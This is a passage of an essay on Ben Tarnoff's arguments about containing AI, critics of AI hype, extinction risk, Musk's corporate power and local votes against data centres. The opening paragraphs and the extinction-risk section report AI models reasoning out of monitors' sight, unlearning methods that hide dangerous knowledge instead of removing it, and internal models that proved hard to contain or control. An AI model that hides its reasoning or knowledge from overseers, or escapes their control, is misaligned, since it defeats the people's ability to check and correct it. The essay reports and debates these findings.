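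Opacity matters because it makes disobedience harder to catch. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Looking inside the models could help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that examining neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviour in retrained models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead, so someone who checked only the model's answers might think the knowledge was gone.

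### What to keep it out of

Even if Tarnoff is right about the models, the Frankenstein story doesn't show that they should be contained. The monster turns to murder after his creator abandons him and nearly everyone else recoils from him. A reader could just as well conclude that people should take responsibility for what they make, which is close to what Dignum says.

People who think a system is unknowable can disagree about whether to restrict it. Tarnoff noted in 2025 that the economist Friedrich Hayek also believed he was describing something unknowable, the market, and wanted to protect it from government interference. Tarnoff wants governments or somebody else to restrict AI. The two men differ in what they expect to happen if a system that nobody understands is left alone, and in whose interests they think it serves. Tarnoff worries that the industry wants to make language models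 "ubiquitous and indispensable", and he thinks it unwise to adopt policies that help it do so.

This is his main disagreement with Dignum, and it is narrower than the choice between a car and a monster suggests, because we contain cars too. As well as fitting them with brakes, we license drivers and keep traffic off the pavement. Dignum would like to replace some of the giant models with smaller, specialised ones that respect workers' expertise, partly because this would weaken the tech monopolies. Tarnoff reports the idea without objecting to it, but he doubts that representatives of government, industry and the public can meet and harmonise their interests. He sees that hope as a "distinctly European" faith in managed capitalism and observes that the big companies are fighting European regulators "tooth and nail".

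That is a fair criticism, but it applies at least as strongly to his own proposal. Somebody would have to decide where AI may be used, and Tarnoff doesn't say in the review who that would be. Companies that resist safety rules would presumably resist exclusion from whole areas of life even harder.

Tarnoff doesn't name the permitted spheres either, and his two arguments would produce different lists. The argument from human experience would permanently bar language models from working as therapists or judges, but it gives little reason to restrict a program that writes software. The argument from opacity and partial obedience applies to all these uses, but it might be most urgent for software, because a model that can run code on other people's computers can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. That argument could weaken if researchers learned to interpret the models and make them reliable,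 so Tarnoff's phrase "at least in the short term" fits it better. He would need to say which argument he is relying on before anyone could write a law.

### Critics who think it is all hype

The critics Tarnoff calls AI deflationists think there is much less to contain. They hold that language models only imitate patterns and that claims of anything more are mainly marketing. He says the disagreement is not just between truth-tellers and OpenAI's marketing department. Researchers also disagree about what a model is doing at a given moment and what words such as "reasoning" mean.

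He names no deflationists, but the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna fit the description fairly well. In September they were still criticizing executives' talk of "superhuman AI" on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (*Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos*, 2026). In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) finds it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models call the source of the models' abilities mysterious. She argues that claims about these abilities extrapolate from scores on a limited set of tests. Without a theory of how the system gets its answers right, she thinks the claims are unsupported and people may be mistaking statistics about words for reasoning.

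Bender and Tarnoff start from the same gap in knowledge. Bender concludes that nobody has justified the claim that the models reason, and Tarnoff that nobody should assume we can control them. These views are compatible, but Bender's point about test scores doesn't help much with the incidents Lindsey describes. Those incidents involved real computer systems, and people have to stop such behavior whether or not they call it reasoning.

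Other left-wing writers object to deflating hype for reasons closer to Tarnoff's politics. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that hype exaggerates what a product can do, and that ending the exaggeration would solve hardly any problems. An employer can use even a mediocre AI to threaten workers with replacement and hold down their wages, much as cheap furniture captured the market even though it didn't last long. They also discuss the US State Department's use of AI to search social media for non-citizens whose speech the department dislikes and cancel their visas. The software will flag the wrong people, but these mistakes help frighten everyone else into silence.

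Tarnoff could accept most of this. But Blix and Glimmer are as dismissive as Bender of the idea that language models think or scheme, while he leaves the question of reasoning open. Their examples also show a weakness in his monster metaphor. Frankenstein's creature is frightening because he escapes his maker's control, whereas the visa software does what officials want, and the people it flags would not be reassured if it obeyed perfectly. Blix and Glimmer even think the software is better at spreading fear because its reasons are unfathomable, so the people who control it may be content not to understand how it works. When Tarnoff warns against giving "such a technology unlimited power" over life and work, he makes it sound as if the technology would hold the power, though elsewhere he usually asks who owns it.

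### "Killing us all"

Tarnoff says in the review that he is "not someone who worries about AI killing us all", but he gives no argument for this. In 2023 he doubted that superintelligence was about to arrive. That may be his reason, but he doesn't repeat it in the review, and it would only justify not worrying yet.

The remark is surprising because he has just said that companies are trying to spread an alien technology that nobody fully understands and that only partly obeys. To conclude from this that there is a risk of extinction, one mainly has to add that the technology may become much more capable than people. Tarnoff could deny that this will happen, or argue that imperfect obedience is far from hostility, but he does neither in the review. The Nation has since run *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which David Futrelle tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

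Some of the people who disagree with him work on the technology. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, although he judged current models to be low-risk. In November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

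Both reports came out months after Tarnoff's review, so he could not have answered them. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and the employees may be wrong. But their fears are harder to dismiss as marketing, since they are arguing against releasing their own companies' products.

Researchers also disagree about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether a rapid jump in AI will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. They also disagree about how well such systems would treat us, and how much comfort to take from today's systems being mostly pretty nice. Tarnoff is interested in friendly aliens and could contribute usefully to that second discussion.

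If Hubinger is even roughly right, containment as Tarnoff describes it may restrict the wrong thing. It would limit where people use AI, but keeping AI out of courtrooms and clinics would do nothing about a model that was already dangerous inside the company that made it. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, a drastic limit on where people use them, but Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

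## Who controls AI, and what he would do about it

If a government kept AI out of courtrooms, the companies that built the models would still control them. Tarnoff writes most fully about that kind of corporate power in *Muskism*, his book with Slobodian.

The book's comparison of Musk with Ford draws on the Regulation School, a group of French theorists who revived the idea of Fordism in the 1970s. As Slobodian and Tarnoff explain in *Muskism as Fordism*, these theorists thought that each phase of capitalism combines a way of making money with institutions and customs that keep society stable enough for the money-making to continue. Under Fordism, factories mass-produced goods, while high wages, collective bargaining and the welfare state allowed workers to buy those goods and gave them reasons to put up with the factory.

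Tarnoff told Bateman that Musk sells "the promise of sovereignty through technology". In an unstable world, families and governments want to rely on themselves, so they buy into Musk's infrastructure and end up relying on him. A household can get a car, solar panels and a battery from Tesla and worry less about the power grid. But as Tarnoff and his co-author pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), the seller can switch these systems off at the press of a button, or charge more for them.

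Slobodian and Tarnoff had more trouble finding Musk's equivalent of high wages. His admirers on X, his social network, can get their posts promoted and earn some money from them. Slobodian and Tarnoff call this a "fan contract", but few people want to live on that income. Musk offers everyone else warnings about immigrants. They think he doesn't need to offer more because organised labour is too weak to demand it.

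### Partners of the state

Tarnoff and Slobodian think Musk's reputation as a libertarian is wrong. They use the term "state symbiosis" for a company's fusion with government, which serves as its funder, customer and partner. SpaceX, his rocket company, began as a Pentagon contractor during the war on terror. In 2009 the Obama administration lent Tesla nearly $500 million, and Slobodian says the company would have failed without it. The government has gained from the relationship too. SpaceX cut the cost of putting things into orbit by more than 90 per cent over two decades, and in 2025 it carried out 95 per cent of American orbital launches.

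Tarnoff thinks generative AI is pushing the rest of the tech industry in the same direction. He told Bell and Chaplin, in *Journalism in the Age of Techno-Kings*, that the platform companies owned few physical assets and let their users do the work. AI companies need enormous data centres, a lot of energy and customers abroad, and governments can help with all of these. The Trump administration has opened federal land to data centres and tried to cut back environmental review. Tarnoff attributes the industry's alliance with Trump mostly to such material interests. He expects a Democratic president to face the same pressure, since AI is now "the whole growth story for the American economy".

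The companies don't always get their way. Tarnoff says the companies and the government are continually renegotiating the balance of power, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses that the company wouldn't allow. In his reading, the Pentagon saw that its ability to fight wars depended increasingly on a few tech firms, and wanted to discipline one of them. Slobodian added that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, as the government had earlier done with the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

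### Grok, SpaceX and Starlink

Early in 2026 Musk merged SpaceX with his AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and had already bought X. Tarnoff told Hendrix (2026), in *Contemplating 'Muskism' and the Age of Trillionaires*, that Musk promoted the merger mainly as a way to put data centres in space. Musk has asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million more satellites. He already has about 11,000, roughly 70 per cent of all those in orbit, and they provide the internet service Starlink. Grok is cleared for use on the Pentagon's classified networks. One company can therefore launch the American military's satellites, provide its internet connection and supply a language model for its secret work.

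The war in Ukraine shows how much such a supplier can matter. Both armies fly drones that depend on satellite internet, and Tarnoff says that Musk restricted Starlink several times and that this "potentially altered the course of the war". Slobodian went further, telling Bateman that a cut-off in late 2022 crippled a Ukrainian offensive. Neither shows how the fighting would have gone otherwise, but their argument depends only on the fact that a businessman could make the decision.

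Grok doesn't give Musk anything like this power yet. An army that loses Grok can buy a language model from another company, but it can't quickly replace Starlink's 11,000 satellites. When Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts in 2025, Musk replied that he would decommission the capsule that carries American astronauts, and Slobodian says there was no substitute for SpaceX. Hegseth could be much harsher with Anthropic, which was easier to replace. The merger might help Musk by tying Grok, which has several rivals, to a product with hardly any, though Tarnoff doesn't make this point.

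The merger also gave xAI a richer owner. According to Jacobin's *Taking a Good, Long Look Into Elon Musk and “Muskism”* (2026), only Tesla and SpaceX among Musk's companies were making a profit in May. SpaceX went public in June, at an expected value of $1.77 trillion. In *What would Muskism be without Musk?* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell considered its share prospectus a prime example of Muskism, noting that it promised a "truth-seeking artificial intelligence" and cities on other planets. Tarnoff compares Musk's hype to an upside-down pyramid, with real cars and rockets at the bottom and a much larger mass of promises on top (Henwood 2026, *En grundlig granskning av Elon Musk och ”muskismen”*, the Swedish text of the Jacobin interview). He similarly considers generative AI both real and oversold.

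Tarnoff worries more about Grok as a source of information. He expects people to get most of their news and facts through chatbots, and the chatbots' owners to decide what they see. Musk has built Grokipedia, a right-wing copy of Wikipedia, and Grok draws on it for its answers. Tarnoff told Bell and Chaplin that he found this one of the more frightening prospects. Competition makes it less frightening, since people who distrust Grok can ask another chatbot.

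Musk's interest in AI also involves merging people with machines. Slobodian pointed out to Hendrix that although OpenAI, which Musk helped found, is usually seen as a safety project, Musk soon afterwards started Neuralink, a brain implant company, to speed up that merger. Tarnoff told Henwood that Musk sees the two as one project, because if people become part of the AI, no separate and hostile superintelligence will arise.

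Tarnoff is most scared by Musk's habit of calling people NPCs, the "non-player characters" that software controls in a video game. He thinks that someone who sees most people this way, and who also expects AGI to make them economically useless, is close to a case for exterminating them. Tarnoff is taking an idea to its logical conclusion, and has no evidence that Musk intends this. He says he doesn't worry about "AI killing us all", but he does worry about what the owners of AI might do to people they no longer need.

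### Objections to the book

Reviewers were mostly favourable, but some doubted how much Musk could explain. In Christianity Today's *Put Not Your Trust in Techno-Kings*, Jeffrey Bilbro called the opening chapter, on apartheid South Africa, the weakest. He found it speculative and thought it unfair to hold apartheid against Musk, who left the country at 17 to avoid military service. Bilbro liked the book's account of how Musk centralises control but complained of "dark insinuations". Another reviewer, excerpted in Book Marks' *Muskism*, found the book "more suggestive than revelatory" and wanted more about the institutions and the wider right that allowed Musk to flourish.

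The second complaint matters more for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no rockets, and we can't learn much from Musk's career about how they will behave. Tarnoff knows that the industry is divided, and told Hendrix that Nvidia's position is quite different from Meta's and that running a large public company is different from being a venture capitalist. The idea of state symbiosis applies well to the other AI companies, because they all need power stations and permits, but the fan contract and the talk of NPCs don't apply to them.

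Bateman's challenge was about efficiency. He described a group of centre-left writers, including Ezra Klein, who want government to cut costs and build things faster, and asked whether they wanted a progressive Muskism. He also asked whether a left-wing president might want her own version of DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Musk fired federal workers and linked government databases in 2025. She could, for instance, have AI search the government's files for crimes committed under Trump.

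Slobodian answered that he couldn't imagine any good use for such centralised searching, because the form itself needed undoing. Tarnoff was willing to reuse some of the precedents and technologies for very different ends, as long as Democrats stopped talking about government as if it were a business. He said government's purpose was to secure people's social rights. Bateman still has a point, since people who are entitled to a benefit also want it to arrive on time. Tarnoff needs a capable government more than Slobodian does, because his own plans depend on one.

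### The votes on data centres

In his June interview with Hendrix, Tarnoff saw "a short-term political opportunity and a long-term political difficulty". The opportunity was that people hate AI. Companies were asking towns to accept noisy data centres and higher electricity bills for a technology that might put residents and their grandchildren out of work. He thought progressives could use this anger, and that data centres would "probably be a major issue" in the midterm elections.

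The forecast was fairly safe, since voters in Monterey Park, California, had banned data centres by 86 per cent to 14 five days before the interview came out, as CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports. But the results on 3 November were still remarkable. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states, and a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. In that town, Harwood, North Dakota, voters turned down extra reviews for industrial projects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

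Mahoney's claim that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned data centres or stopped all the planned ones is too strong. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists some measures that were only advisory, in Illinois and New Jersey, and one in Wisconsin that merely requires voters' approval for developments costing more than $450 million. Towns where people are already angry are also more likely to hold a vote, but opposition isn't confined to them. A Gallup poll cited in the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* found that 71 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area.

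Data centres were also an issue in the bigger races. Sherrod Brown made them central to his successful Senate campaign in Ohio. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want to pause construction. This could matter especially in Maine, where the legislature had already passed a moratorium but the previous governor vetoed it. A network of political groups with money from AI investors spent millions with little success. Ruddock adds that one issue seldom decides a statewide race, and that many voters were thinking about grocery prices.

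Tarnoff was right that data centres would matter, but it is less clear that the anger over them is progressive. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes how Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, restricted data centres after his Republican opponent called him too friendly to tech firms. People may also object to the buildings more than to AI. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that voters nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. A company that paid for its own power stations might win over some of these voters without giving up any control of AI.

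### What a moratorium would be for

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national moratorium on data centres. Tarnoff asked of the proposal, "What are you buying time towards?" He thought there was interesting work to do on sharing the benefits of AI more widely, but found OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals thin. He considered it more urgent to move the American economy away from "a one-way bet on AI".

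Such a bet is financially risky, but Tarnoff's main objection is political. When growth depends on one industry, a government has to bargain with the few people who run it, and they know it has no alternative. He would therefore build up biotech, drawing on the success of mRNA vaccines, and a green industry making electric cars, batteries and solar panels. A government could then play one group of capitalists against another. Tarnoff says this is what Franklin Roosevelt did best, and that the New Deal would have been impossible without it.

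He doubts it will work. Joe Biden tried to create a green industry in a few years, and his main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, almost failed in the Senate. Tarnoff says it passed because people like Bill Gates lobbied the Democratic senator Joe Manchin. He found this depressing, since a strong green industry could have applied the pressure itself. China's government can coordinate investment and production, while the American government mostly offers private companies incentives to invest. Tarnoff was "skeptical" that these incentives could produce a rival to Silicon Valley, but he saw no better hope.

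Tarnoff came close to noticing another problem. One of the futures he and Slobodian imagine for Musk is "Carbon Musk", who goes back to selling clean energy once a Democrat is in the White House. Tesla already makes electric cars, batteries and solar panels, so a government that spent heavily on green industry to escape the AI companies could easily find itself negotiating with Musk again. Biotech firms might not be much of a counterweight either, if they come to depend on AI for their research.

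The plan also leaves out workers, who did much to bring about the New Deal order. In *Muskism as Fordism*, Slobodian and Tarnoff follow the economist Michel Aglietta in tracing that order to the fierce struggles of American workers in the 1930s and 1940s, but they write that the working class has now "virtually ceased to exist as an organized force". Divisions among capitalists may help a government that already wants to redistribute power, but they don't give it a reason to do so. The voters who turned against data centres might give it one, if anyone can keep them united after the data centres have gone elsewhere.

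### Who would own it?

Even if it worked, Tarnoff's plan would give governments more partners to bargain with without changing who controls AI. That is surprising, because he has argued for public and cooperative ownership of the internet. Bateman gave him a chance to discuss public ownership in April by asking about the Trump administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel and OpenAI's proposal for a public investment fund that might hold shares in AI companies.

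Tarnoff neither endorsed nor rejected these ideas. He said that progressives like him had grown up thinking of any transfer of power from business to government as progress, and that this view no longer worked. For example, the Pentagon increases public power when it forces an AI company to drop its limits on military use. He welcomed the confusion because it would make people think harder about what they wanted. Slobodian was more specific, suggesting data cooperatives and a voice for workers in how companies are run. He mentioned a Spanish model with one board for employees and another for shareholders.

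Tarnoff's caution is reasonable, but it leaves him with no AI equivalent of his earlier argument. A town that can lay its own broadband cable still lacks the money and equipment to train a leading language model. Public ownership of AI would probably have to be national, and in 2026 that would mean handing it to the Trump administration.

Open-weight models from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now offer a cheaper way to get some independence from the big American companies. The developers publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned, so that anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. Some American companies have adopted these models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that his company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen, which he found good, fast and cheap.

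This weakens the idea that a very small group controls AI. Musk switched off Starlink, but nobody can do the same to a model that a customer runs on its own machines. A university or a trade union could run one too, which is perhaps the nearest thing in AI to the community networks Tarnoff admires. But the users didn't train the model and still need someone to make the next one. Many will also rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so cheap models may take business from OpenAI without reducing the cloud companies' power.

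Some American politicians consider the Chinese models a security risk and want to keep them out of government use. Whatever its security merits, a ban would protect American AI companies from cheap competition for government business, which is the sort of help Tarnoff expects the state to give them. Open models would also complicate his proposal to restrict AI, since officials can regulate a few large companies much more easily than everyone who has downloaded a model.
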